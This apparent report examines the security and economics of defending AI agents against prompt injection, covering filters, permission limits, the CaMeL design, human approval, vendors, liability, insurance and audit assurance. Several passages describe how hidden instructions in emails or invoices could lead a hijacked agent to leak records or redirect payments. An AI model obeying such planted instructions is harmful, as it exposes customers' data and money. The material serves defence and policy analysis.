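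Anthropic uses both kinds of check in auto mode, now the default for its coding agent. One filter inspects incoming material and another can block the agent from taking dangerous actions, so an attacker has to get past both. This arrangement had the perfect score in the browser test, but the test can't show how much the second filter contributed.

Failed actions are useful warnings too. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack over several attempts, so a company that logs its agent's failed tool calls may notice an attack before it succeeds. If an agent that normally opens one customer record at a time tries to open 400, someone should find out why, even if the system blocked the attempt.

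### Limiting the damage when a filter fails

#### Narrow permissions

David C recommends fixed limits on what an agent can do, enforced by ordinary software rather than by another language model. One simple rule, from an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that while a model is processing information from someone, it should have no more rights than that person.

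At the wholesaler, an agent reading a customer's email would be able to open only that customer's record. An attacker who hijacked the agent could make it reveal only the attacker's own address and order history, which the attacker already knows. The rule is useless if an attacker can forge a customer's email address, so the wholesaler would have to be sure who sent the email. The rule also prevents some useful work, such as comparing one customer's complaint with similar complaints from others. The wholesaler could give that job to a separate agent that cannot send email.

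Such a limit blocks every attempt, no matter how many times an attacker rewords the email, unless the software that enforces it has a bug, as Meta's recovery tool did. Companies therefore need to test the limits as well.

The drop in incidents that DataTribe reports for companies with narrow permissions is weak evidence that narrow permissions prevent incidents. Besides taking other precautions, those companies may use agents only for simple jobs that need few permissions and rarely go wrong. The figures also come from a survey, so hindsight can distort them. A manager whose agent has just leaked data is more likely to describe its permissions as too broad.

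A company with many similar agents could get better evidence by restricting half of them, chosen at random, and counting incidents in both groups for several months. It would also need to record how many tasks each group completed, because the restrictions also limit useful work.

#### Separating instructions from data

Researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich have gone further with CaMeL, a design that stops untrusted text from choosing what an agent does (Debenedetti et al., 2025, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*). CaMeL divides the work between two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. The second reads the untrusted material and extracts what the program needs, such as an order number, but can't use any tools.

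Ordinary software then runs the program, tracking where each piece of data came from and checking fixed rules before every action. Suppose an employee asks the agent to find the order number in an email and look up the delivery date. Hidden text in the email might tell the second model to send the customer list to a stranger. The attack fails because that model can't send anything and the program has no step for sending a list.

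The extra security makes agents somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77%, compared with 84% for the same kind of system without the defence. Many companies would accept that loss for an agent that handles payments, but might not for one that only sorts mail.

CaMeL can't check whether an email is true. If the program pays the account named in an invoice, an attacker can put a different account number in the invoice. The wholesaler would need a rule that payments go only to accounts already on file. Someone has to write such rules for every kind of action and update them as the business changes.

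The design also works best when the user's request determines the steps in advance. In much of the wholesaler's work, the agent's next step depends on the customer's email. The wholesaler could write a fixed program for each of a few categories, such as "change of address", "late delivery" or "other", and let the second model choose among them. An attacker might still get the model to choose the wrong category, but could not add a new one.

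Some of CaMeL's researchers later helped write a paper on which designs suit which kinds of agent, and David C recommends both it and the CaMeL paper. Like CaMeL, Microsoft's FIDES tracks information through an agent and uses fixed rules to block unsafe actions, according to PYMNTS. These designs protect more firmly than a filter, but a company usually has to build its agent around them, which is much more work than adding a guardrail to an existing one.

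#### Human approval

Asking an employee to approve risky actions is the simplest of these measures, and it works best when the agent rarely asks. Someone who has approved 200 harmless requests in a morning is unlikely to read the next one carefully. The calculation about false alarms applies here too, because almost every request will be legitimate.

The employee also needs information that the attacker can't change. If a hijacked agent writes its own explanation, it may describe a fraudulent payment change as a routine correction. A safer approval screen would take the old account number and the date of the last change directly from the database, and show the new number beside them. For a large payment, the employee should phone the supplier on a number already on file. The call takes several minutes, so the wholesaler can do it for bank details but not for every change of address.

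### What to leave to vendors

Testing is probably the job best suited to a separate vendor. A specialist can keep developing new attacks and try them on many companies' agents, while the wholesaler would struggle to employ even one such expert. Anthropic has its own testers but still relied on Gray Swan, whose stronger attacker exposed a weakness in Opus 5 that the older attacker had largely missed. The vendor should test the complete agent, with its real tools and permissions, and be free to report poor results.

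Vendors can also provide useful filters, logs and inventories of agents, especially for companies that use models from several developers. A filter that stops nine attacks in ten is worth having if one successful attack does little harm. Vendors can supply the software that enforces permissions. They also see attacks on many customers and can pass on what they learn.

Only a model's developer can train it to resist hidden instructions or change which model answers a suspicious request. A startup could not have traced Fable 5.1's coding failures to Opus 4.8 without knowing which model had answered, and even then it could not have fixed the cause. Customers who rent a model depend on the developer for this part of their protection, whichever guardrail they buy.

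The company that uses an agent is responsible for deciding what it may do. A vendor can recommend that the wholesaler's agent never change bank details by itself, and can sell a product that enforces the rule. But the wholesaler knows how often its suppliers really change banks, which employee can recognise a false request and how large a loss it could survive. If the wholesaler gives the agent access to every customer record because setting up narrower rights is tedious, a vendor's guardrail can make theft less likely, but an attacker who gets past it could still take all the records.

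## What are the arguments for and against leaving AI security to a market?

Competition is good at producing new defences, but it mainly rewards vendors for preventing losses to their own customers. When the wholesaler's agent leaks a file, much of the harm falls on people who chose neither the agent nor its guardrail. Economists have studied this and other weaknesses of security markets since about 2000, and most of their arguments apply to AI with little change.

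### The case for a market

Nobody yet knows which defences for AI agents will work best, so it helps that a market lets hundreds of vendors try filters, narrow permissions, testing with automated attacks and other ideas at the same time. Customers can leave vendors whose products fail. A government agency or a single dominant supplier would probably back fewer approaches and take longer to abandon a bad one.

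A statistical example in Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) gives a reason to want many people searching for flaws. Suppose a program has a million bugs and its defenders have found 100,000. If an attacker finds one bug, there is only a 10% chance that the defenders already know about it. More teams, searching in different ways, would improve those odds. But Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, concluded from the example that attacking a large system is easier than defending it, because the attacker needs only one bug.

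Investors emphasise speed. CyberScoop's *AI is separating the companies built to scale*, an article by venture investors, argues that AI has cut the time and cost of building security products, so small technical teams can move much faster. Oreskovic (2025), in *AI is the common threat*, quotes Guru Chahal of the venture firm Lightspeed on what makes security unusual: "As soon as you up your game, they up theirs." If that is right, defenders need companies that are under pressure to keep improving. These investors also profit when security startups sell for high prices, although the CyberScoop article warns that some valuations have outpaced performance.

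Buyers who fear losses pay for protection. The consultancy BCG surveyed about 300 security leaders in 2026, and more than 80% were still increasing their budgets into 2027. Cybersecurity spending grew by 12% in 2025, compared with the 7% BCG's respondents had expected.

Supporters of the market can also point out that earlier security markets moved quickly. Companies were selling antivirus software within a few years of the first PC viruses, and Google agreed to pay $32 billion for the cloud security startup Wiz when it was about five years old. But a high price shows only that customers and acquirers wanted the product, not how many break-ins it prevented.

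Demand for AI security has grown more slowly than the budgets suggest. In BCG's survey, only 23% of companies monitored or logged their agents, and fewer than 20% had adopted prompt injection detection. Companies with more of these controls reported less harm, though well-run companies may be better at both adopting controls and avoiding harm. Most security leaders had already reduced their number of suppliers in 18 of the 24 product categories BCG tracks. For security tools with AI built in, they strongly preferred AI laboratories and large platforms to startups. A market can therefore produce hundreds of competing approaches while most customers consider only a few.

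### Buyers who can't tell good from bad

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed how hidden quality can ruin a market. Sellers of used cars know which ones are bad ("lemons") but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them. The average quality of the cars for sale falls, so buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw theirs too.

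In one version of Akerlof's model, no cars sell, even though every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner and each sale would benefit both sides. Quality is spread evenly from worthless to excellent. At any price in that range, owners offer only the cars they value at less than that price. On average, those cars are worth half the price to their owners and three quarters of it to buyers, so nobody buys.

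The same could happen with guardrails. Suppose a good one is worth $90,000 a year to the wholesaler and costs its vendor $60,000 to provide, mostly in salaries for people who study new attacks. A poor one is worth $20,000 and costs $10,000. If the wholesaler can't tell them apart and thinks both equally likely, it will pay at most $55,000. The good vendor loses money at that price, so it either leaves the market or dismisses its researchers and sells a poor guardrail. Once buyers notice, they won't pay more than $20,000.

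Anderson applied this argument to security products in 2001. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), used it to explain why so much commercial software has flaws that its makers could easily have prevented. Customers reward new features and being first to market because they can see both, but they won't pay extra for careful testing that they can't see.

#### Sellers may not know either

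Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, objects that sellers in Akerlof's model know what they are selling, while security vendors often don't. The owner of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps, but not that it stops burglars. A burglar hired to test the alarm may be less skilled than a real one, or may not report honestly, and real burglars change their methods once they know about the alarm. According to an earlier post on Grigg's blog, Financial Cryptography (2006), the seller has the information in the used-car market, the buyer has it in insurance, and neither has it in security.

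Anderson and Moore partly agree, since they note that many vendors don't know how secure their own software is. In AI, for example, Anthropic's older test largely missed the weakness of Claude Opus 5 on coding tasks, although Anthropic had strong reasons to find it and far better access to the model than any customer.

Buyers may be just as poor at judging the security they already have. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) discusses a survey by Forrester for Microsoft and the security company RSA. Nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely between companies.

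Grigg expects people in this position to copy each other, because a manager who buys what everyone else buys is hard to blame after an attack, whether or not the product works. Anderson had already made a similar point about managers who choose big-name suppliers to protect their jobs. BCG's finding that security leaders prefer laboratories and large platforms fits this explanation, but those suppliers may also have better products.

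#### Testing and reputation

Akerlof described several ways markets deal with hidden quality, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. A brand name lets customers punish a company for a bad product by refusing to buy from it again, but only if they notice that the product failed. If a hidden instruction leads the wholesaler to pay a false invoice, the wholesaler may blame a careless clerk and renew its contract for the guardrail that failed.

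Guarantees depend on the seller being able to estimate how often it will have to pay out. A carmaker can predict how many gearboxes will break, but a guardrail vendor that promises to repay stolen money can't predict the losses from attacks that nobody has invented yet. A small vendor may also be bankrupt by the time the customer claims.

Testing is the better reply to Grigg because it can produce information that neither buyers nor vendors had. Anderson and Moore describe markets in which companies pay researchers for undiscovered flaws. The price of a flaw roughly measures security, since it reflects how hard the flaw was to find. A guardrail vendor could offer $50,000 to anyone who hijacks a test agent behind its product. If skilled people try for months and nobody collects, buyers have some evidence that the product is hard to get past, which they couldn't get from an advertisement.

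A market for security flaws can also cause harm. Anderson and Moore warn that rewards may lead people to find flaws that nobody would otherwise have looked for. A company that buys flaws and warns only its subscribers could profit from leaking them to attackers, because the leaks would give others a reason to subscribe. Public rules on who learns of a flaw, and when, would reduce both dangers. Buyers would also need to know who paid for any published test.

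### How much should a company spend?

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) compares what a company spends on security with its expected loss, which is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability. For example, a 10% chance of losing $10 million is an expected loss of $1 million.

Suppose that is the wholesaler's expected loss, and that spending z dollars on security reduces it to

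1,000,000 / (az + 1)

The number *a* measures how much protection each dollar buys. If *a* is 0.00001, the first $100,000 cuts the expected loss from $1 million to $500,000. The next $100,000 cuts it only to about $333,000, because the wholesaler fixes the easiest problems first.

The wholesaler wants the lowest total of remaining loss and spending:

1,000,000 / (az + 1) + z

It should keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. In calculus, that means setting the derivative of the total to zero:

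1,000,000a / (az + 1)² = 1

Since 1,000,000a is 10, az + 1 is the square root of 10, or about 3.162. Therefore az is about 2.162 and z is about $216,000. The remaining expected loss is about $316,000, and removing it would cost more than it would save.

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of formulas, a company should never spend more than about 37% (1/e) of its expected loss. For the formula used here, the limit is 25%, and the wholesaler's $216,000 is just under 22%.

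The 37% ceiling does not always hold. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives a formula that meets all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions but makes it worth spending nearly 50% of the expected loss. If one condition is relaxed slightly, the figure can approach 100%. However, the 2016 article *Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that mathematicians have extended the 37% result to many other formulas. A company can use the ceiling as a rule of thumb, but it is not a reason to refuse a defence that clearly pays for itself.

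#### Where the model fits AI badly

The model covers one threat in one period and excludes catastrophic losses. It assumes that the company cares only about average losses, that security has no start-up costs, and that spending doesn't change how often attackers try.

For AI agents, the most doubtful assumption is that each dollar keeps buying the same protection. Attackers who practise against a filter lower the value of a, and nobody tells the customer. Suppose a vendor claims that a is 0.00001, and the wholesaler believes it and spends $216,000, but the true value is a tenth of that claimed. The wholesaler's expected loss falls by only about $178,000, so it would have done better to spend nothing. Being unable to judge a product's quality therefore affects how much companies spend as well as which product they choose.

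Gordon and Loeb's second family of formulas describes information that becomes extremely expensive to protect when it is very vulnerable. In one of their examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only if an attack's chance of success before any spending is between about 10% and 70%. Below that range the information is already safe enough, and above it each dollar reduces the risk too little. An agent that a practised attacker can nearly always hijack may be above that range, in which case its owner would do better to remove its access to valuable data than to buy another filter.

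### Losses that fall on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the person making it. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's example of a computer owner who might spend $100 to protect their own machine, but not even $1 to stop attackers using it against Amazon or Microsoft. So although antivirus vendors had responded quickly to viruses, customers bought too little protection once viruses began using infected computers to attack others.

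The US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) likewise argued that companies may rationally spend less on security than would be best for society, because attacks on them also hurt others. The theft of tokens from Salesloft Drift, for example, exposed the data of Drift's customers.

The Gordon-Loeb model can show the size of the gap. Suppose attacks on the wholesaler's agent would cause expected losses of $4 million in total, with $1 million falling on the wholesaler and $3 million on its customers and partners. The best level of spending for everyone together follows from the same calculation:

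(az + 1)² = 4,000,000a = 40

This makes az + 1 about 6.325 and z about $532,000, almost two and a half times what the wholesaler would choose for itself. The extra $316,000 would save other people about $474,000 but the wholesaler only about $158,000, so a wholesaler that considered only its own finances would not spend it. Following the 37% rule would not raise spending to $532,000 either, because that is more than half of the wholesaler's own expected loss.

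#### What liability can do

If the wholesaler had to compensate everyone its agent harmed, its own expected loss would be $4 million and it would choose to spend $532,000. Liability appeals to economists who otherwise favour markets mainly because it creates this incentive without anyone having to tell the company which guardrail to buy.

Cash machines provide some evidence about the effects of liability. When American customers disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong or refund the money. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson reports that banks in those three countries became careless and suffered widespread fraud. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. Liability may therefore improve how companies use their security budgets,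 even if it doesn't increase them. The countries also differ in other ways, so the rules on disputes may not explain the whole difference.

Anderson and Moore recommend giving liability to whoever can best manage the risk. Managing the risk of an AI agent usually takes several companies. The developer trains the model to resist hidden instructions, the wholesaler decides which records the agent can open, and a vendor updates the guardrail. If a court makes only one of them pay, the others have less reason to do their part, such as improving the model or limiting the agent's access. Splitting the cost would give each of them some incentive, but a court would have to work out how much each contributed to the loss.

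Vendors also try to avoid liability through their contracts. Grigg quotes a typical disclaimer, which says that a product "performs as documented and may not be suitable for your purpose". Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, but the wholesaler will probably have to accept the standard ones.

Someone whose data appears for sale may also never learn which company's agent leaked it. If victims recover only $1 million of their $3 million, the wholesaler's expected loss is $2 million and its best spend is about $347,000, which closes less than half of the gap. A court also can't collect money that a company doesn't have, so a startup with $5 million in the bank faces much the same penalty for a $50 million disaster as for a $5 million one.

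### Defences that everyone shares

Anderson and Moore compare security to the defence of a medieval city. If each family guards a stretch of the wall, the city's safety depends on the laziest family. If two champions settle the war in single combat, it depends only on the city's best fighter. In a war of attrition, it depends on everyone's effort.

Companies that connect their agents to each other's services depend on each other's security. If each of ten suppliers has an independent 2% chance of leaking a token in a given year, there is an 18% chance that at least one will. With 50 suppliers, the chance is 64%. A company can limit what each token can access, but it can't ensure that its suppliers protect those tokens.

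Progress in research on new attacks depends largely on the most successful team. Once one team discovers how to hijack a class of agents and publishes a defence, everyone can use it, so each company would prefer that another paid for the work. Testing depends more on total effort, since different testers find different flaws. Varian's model of total effort, which Anderson and Moore describe, predicts that the party with the most to gain relative to its costs will do the work while everyone else benefits without contributing. In AI security that party is often a large laboratory, which chooses research that suits its own products.

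Some shared defences are also hard to get started. For example, a new standard that lets agents prove which company they act for would be of little use to the first company that adopts it, because no other agents could respond. Anderson and Moore point out that safer versions of basic internet protocols had this problem, while SSH, a secure login system, spread because it immediately helped each company that installed it. Designers of security standards for agents could likewise make sure that early adopters benefit even if nobody follows them.

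#### Public and volunteer work

Volunteers and public bodies already provide much of the shared knowledge in AI security, including OWASP's lists, NIST's taxonomy and the prompt injection benchmark that AISI and CAISI helped build. MITRE also publishes ATLAS, a free catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems.

However, somebody still has to turn a catalogue of attacks into software that blocks them, keep that software up to date and help users when it fails. Open-source tools can do part of that work, but Promptfoo shows how much a popular free tool can depend on one small company, which a larger one can buy. Volunteers also choose problems that interest them or their employers, and few people want to repeatedly test old products.

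Independent testing of guardrails is neglected, and public money would probably do the most good there. A vendor has little reason to pay for a fair comparison that a competitor might win, and a single customer can't afford one. A market is also unlikely to pay for these tests because they would help customers who contributed nothing. A public body could pay skilled attackers to test the major guardrails and publish the results. It would have to repeat the tests with new attacks, because vendors would soon tune their products to the old ones.

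### Customers who cannot pay

There is little good evidence on how small companies and public bodies protect their AI. Surveys mostly cover organisations that can afford a head of security, which excludes places like a village school or a ten-person accounting firm. Lightspeed surveyed 200 chief security officers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and 75% had experienced or suspected an AI-related incident in the past year. BCG also surveyed security leaders.

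The Gordon-Loeb model suggests why such organisations may buy nothing, even if their managers are sensible. Consider a shop with an expected loss of $100,000 and the same value of a as before. Its first dollar of spending would reduce the expected loss by $1, and each further dollar would reduce it by less, so the best budget is zero. Any fixed cost, such as a day of a consultant's time, would make buying even less worthwhile.

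Ten such shops would have the same combined expected loss as the wholesaler. If one defence could protect all of them, their best joint budget would be $216,000, or $21,600 each. Each shop's expected loss would fall from $100,000 to about $32,000, so the shop would be about $47,000 better off after paying its share.

In a market, protection built for large customers often reaches small ones without outside help. A vendor can sell small customers the same filter it built for a bank, and Microsoft or an email provider can turn protection on by default. This may happen faster as large security companies buy startups. These examples are a strong argument against the claim that markets ignore small customers.

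A market works less well when protection needs local knowledge. For example, somebody has to decide which records a school's AI assistant may open and who approves its messages to parents. A default setting can help by giving the assistant very little access at first. But the supplier may earn more if its assistant seems capable on the first day, and the school may not know to turn some features off.

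The case for government help is stronger for public bodies. A school can't raise its prices after an attack or close the service that an agent supports. Much of the loss would also fall on pupils and parents, so the school's own budget is a poor guide to how much protection is worthwhile. A government could buy a safe configuration once for all its schools, but a mistake in it would affect them all.

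### Can insurers do the work?

Insurers could correct several of these failures together. They can demand good controls before they sell a policy, charge careless companies more, and learn from claims which products work. Anderson and Moore describe this hope for cybersecurity in general. A policy that covers claims against the insured company would also make liability more useful, because victims could collect more than a small company owns.

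Insurance can also weaken the incentive to prevent losses. If a policy covered every loss and cost the same whatever the wholesaler did, the wholesaler would have no financial reason to spend on security. Insurers therefore need to make customers bear part of each loss, or check how customers protect themselves.

#### Exclusions in 2026

For years, many insurance policies covered some AI losses without mentioning AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, a cyber policy might cover a data breach that involved an AI system, and a technology company's professional liability policy might cover errors in its software.

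Insurers are now setting clearer limits on coverage, mostly by excluding AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These are the basic policies that pay when a business injures someone or damages their property. The definition of generative AI in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* covers models that can create "content or responses", which includes the wholesaler's agent. The insurer Berkley introduced a separate exclusion that it calls "absolute", according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

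S&P Global reported that by February, AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American had asked regulators for permission to limit AI claims. In a July opinion article, *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*, LaPorte (2026) wrote that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies. Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion, but doesn't show how many customers' policies include one. Insurers appeared that month to be preparing to exclude AI from some policies, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). By November, the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

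The ISO exclusions matter less for AI security than for other AI risks, because stolen data and hijacked accounts usually fall under cyber policies. The main problem with those policies is uncertainty about AI coverage. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers are silent on AI and that the market has no clear standard. An expert at the broker WTW says in *The cyber market is still working out AI coverage* (Snape, 2026) that even the brokers who help companies choose a policy vary in their knowledge of AI.

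Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers have spent years defining what counts as a hack, and that AI agents are now raising new questions. If a hidden instruction makes the wholesaler's agent email a customer file to a stranger, the agent has used permissions the wholesaler gave it, and nobody has stolen a password or broken into a server. The insurer might call that a hack or something like an employee's mistake, and the wholesaler may not find out which until it makes a claim.

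The exclusions will also cause disputes over which losses "arise out of" AI, according to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026). The attack on Meta's account recovery tool shows how hard that can be to decide. Meta blamed separate code, but an insurer with an AI exclusion could argue that the attackers had gone through an AI tool.

#### Why insurers are nervous

An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million to an attack in a year, should expect about $10 million in claims. If the attacks are independent, claims will stay below about $20 million in more than 99% of years, so the insurer can set a price and keep a modest reserve.

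Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same model and guardrail, and one new attack works on everyone. The expected cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer faces no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion of claims in the other. It must hold far more money or pay other insurers to share the risk, and it will pass on the cost. Real portfolios lie between these extremes. Anderson and Moore identified such shared risks as one reason cyber insurance was still underdeveloped in 2006, and reliance on a few popular AI models could make the problem worse.

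Insurers can hardly refuse every customer that uses AI. *Viewpoint*, a commentary on the cyber insurance industry's "AI blind spot" (Phillips, 2026), cites a McKinsey figure that 88% of organisations regularly use AI tools. Insurers can cap what they pay for a single event or charge more, but they need claims data to set a good price, and they won't collect that data if they exclude AI.

#### Cover linked to a standard

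Some new insurers see AI risk as a business opportunity. George Lewin-Smith, chief executive of the startup Testudo, told S&P Global that AI risk would eventually affect every type of insurance. Testudo sells AI cover, so this prediction also helps its sales.

The clearest link between insurance and security controls is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents and holds the certificate, says the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company developed the standard with researchers from MIT, MITRE and Stanford. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026), a certified company must go through red-teaming every quarter and a review of its controls every year. Quarterly tests suit AI better than annual ones, although a company may change its model or connectors several times between tests.

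ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and that the certificate made insurance available for agents its customers deploy. The policy can cover errors such as an agent giving a customer incorrect information. This is real progress because a buyer can get financial protection as well as a certificate. But the buyer can't tell from the number of tests how many attacks succeeded or whether the attackers could adapt.

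Insurance is better evidence of security when the people who set the standard lose money if a certified agent fails, because they then have a reason to make the tests hard and to withdraw certificates. That reason is much weaker if they earn mainly from issuing certificates and another insurer pays the claims. A buyer should therefore ask who pays the claims, what the coverage limit is and whether the policy covers prompt injection by name.

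Insurers may not learn much about AI risk from a customer's usual cyber controls. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's argument that standard controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. That figure depends on which incidents are in the sample. Public databases include chatbots that give bad advice, which no firewall would prevent. Kenneally also has an interest in the conclusion, because her company, DLTASKOP, aims to give insurers new evidence for pricing AI risk. But the conclusion is plausible for prompt injection, since a strong password doesn't stop an agent from obeying a malicious email.

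Kenneally says insurers are removing AI coverage from policies faster than they are adding it. While that continues, insurance will do little to improve AI security for most companies, because an insurer has no reason to help prevent a loss it doesn't cover.

### Which failures remain?

Buyers struggle to judge the quality of security products, and this is the failure a market has the best chance of reducing. Buyers want better information, good vendors want to prove themselves, and public tests could help both at modest cost. Platforms can add basic protection cheaply, so small customers will probably get a decent level of it, though many will still give their agents too much access.

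Harm to other people will be much harder to fix. Testing doesn't help if a company knows its agent is risky but expects others to bear the loss. Liability would help, but victims often can't trace a leak, several companies share the blame, and insurers are withdrawing coverage for some claims. A law requiring companies to report serious attacks on their agents would make liability more effective, because victims would know whom to sue. It would also give insurers the data they need to price the risk.

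These remedies do least to reduce dependence on the same few products. It is sensible for a company to choose the most popular model and the best-tested guardrail, and public test results would encourage others to do the same. But when many companies use the same products, attackers have reason to spend months practising against them. No customer gains enough from being different to pay for a less popular product, so any deliberate variety would have to come from governments, which buy for many organisations, or from insurers that charge more when too many of their customers share a supplier.

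## How far can a buyer trust assurance that the seller provides or pays for?

Assurance that a seller pays for is usually good evidence that someone did a specific job, such as reviewing how the seller manages passwords or attacking its product for two weeks. It is much weaker evidence that the product will stop the attackers a buyer faces. The seller normally chooses the examiner, sets the scope and decides which results to release. The main forms of assurance differ in how much of this control the seller gives up.

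| Form, from weakest to strongest | What the examiner looks at | Who usually pays | Who controls publication | What a good result leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's claim | Nothing an outsider can check | Vendor | Vendor | Almost everything |
| Vendor's own tests | Attacks the vendor chose | Vendor | Vendor | Whether other attacks would work |
| Commissioned red-team | The product, within an agreed scope | Vendor | Usually the vendor | Whether a better team, or more time, would succeed |
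| SOC 2 report or ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Controls and management processes | Vendor | Mostly the vendor | Whether the product resists attack |
| Independent audit with real access | Systems, records and staff | The audited company or donors | The auditor, often subject to redactions | Anything the auditor could not see, and later changes |

### Claims, tests and commissioned red-teams

If a guardrail vendor tells the wholesaler that its product blocks 99% of prompt injections, that figure means little unless the vendor also explains how it tested the product. A listing in a directory of ethical AI firms may rest only on the vendor's own description of itself.

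Published tests are easier to trust than unpublished ones, because other people can examine the method. Some sellers even publish results that reflect badly on them, as Anthropic did when it reported that an attacker had hijacked one of Anthropic's own models in more than half of attempts. But a buyer rarely knows what a seller has left out.

A vendor can mislead buyers without publishing anything false. Suppose a guardrail misses one attack in ten, and the vendor pays a laboratory to try 20 attacks on it. The guardrail has about a 12% chance of blocking all 20. If the vendor pays for five such tests, each with different attacks, the chance of at least one perfect score is about 48%. The vendor can then advertise that test and leave out the other four.

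Scientists guard against this by registering a study before they run it, which commits them to a question and a measure of success. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits for the developers of the most capable models, and recommends registering tests of AI in the same way. A guardrail vendor could do this at almost no cost by announcing each test in advance and promising to publish the result.

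A vendor that commissions a red team brings in outside skill but still writes the contract. Brundage and colleagues reviewed how outsiders were assessing frontier models at the end of 2025. Most of these evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Some developers did not name the evaluators they had used. The review covers AI laboratories, not guardrail startups, but a startup that hires a red team has at least as much control over the terms.

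Even an honest report may not cover the system the buyer uses. After a red team tests a guardrail, the vendor might loosen its settings because customers complain about false alarms. The team might also have tested the most expensive version when the buyer bought the cheapest. Parts that are safe on their own can also create a weakness when combined, as when one of Anthropic's safeguards passed suspicious requests to an older model that was easier to hijack.

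The wholesaler should therefore ask for the full report rather than the summary, because it needs to know which version and settings were tested, when, how many attempts the testers made, and which attacks worked. A vendor has good reason to withhold the details of a flaw it hasn't fixed yet, but it can still disclose how many flaws the testers found and how serious they were.

### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 cover

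Large customers often ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report before they sign a contract. Promise Legal's *SOC 2 Compliance Roadmap for Startups (2025)* describes SOC 2 as a security audit standard for service organisations, such as cloud software companies. An accounting firm compares the supplier's controls with criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Typical controls include removing the accounts of people who leave, keeping logs and practising how to respond to a break-in.

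A Type 1 SOC 2 report gives the accountant's opinion on whether the supplier's controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. Either report is an opinion with a list of exceptions, so a supplier that calls itself "SOC 2 certified" is simplifying. The supplier pays the accountant and normally shows the report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

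ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. To meet it, a company must set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, and keep improving how it does these things. The company pays a certification body to check these arrangements, and the body normally returns every year during a three-year cycle.

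Neither standard tests how well a product resists attack. Two guardrail vendors could both hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if one's product stops 95% of a set of attacks and the other's stops 40%. The weaker vendor might manage the risk well, by measuring its failure rate, recording the risk, assigning someone to reduce it and reviewing progress every quarter, and still leave the wholesaler's inbox badly protected.

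The certificates help a buyer judge a different risk, that attackers will get in through the vendor. A guardrail supplier may hold copies of the wholesaler's email and a token that gives access to the wholesaler's systems. The thieves who stole data from Salesloft Drift's customers needed only the tokens, so ordinary controls on who can reach them matter a great deal. A buyer should want both a recent Type 2 report from any vendor with that kind of access and a test of the product.

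In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) describe the same split in audits of AI, with some examining how an organisation manages its technology and others examining what the technology does. They add that people who study one kind seldom talk to those who study the other. They designed a process that covers both. The assessor interviews everyone from managers to the people the system affects, examines data and test results, scores each stage of the work against a written rubric, and recommends improvements.

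The researchers tried their prototype on a tool that labels business documents at a large private firm and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. The process revealed problems specific to each system, and the six experts they interviewed were broadly favourable. But two pilots that the designers ran themselves are weak evidence, and the researchers do not claim to have shown that a better process causes a better system. They call for larger and longer studies.

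Kim and colleagues present assurance as voluntary, but a vendor may gain little by paying for a strict check on its guardrail, because buyers who can't judge the guardrail may not be able to judge the check either. Brundage and colleagues count weak incentives among the main obstacles to auditing. They suggest that governments require audits when they buy AI and that insurers offer better terms to companies that use audited models.

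### The accusations against Delve

A SOC 2 report is worth having only if the accountant reaches an independent opinion. In spring 2026, auditor independence became the central issue in a dispute over Delve, a startup that sells software for preparing such reports. In a post titled *Delve*, an anonymous accuser called DeepDelver published what they presented as a leaked spreadsheet and leaked audit reports, and alleged that Delve hosted web pages listing security measures its customers had never put in place.

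The accuser claimed to write for several people who were disappointed with Delve's service and had decided to investigate together. According to The American Bazaar, they alleged that Delve produced "fake evidence", including records of board meetings that never happened, and wrote conclusions for auditors who approved them without real checks. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds the allegation that some conclusions existed before the end of the period they were supposed to cover.

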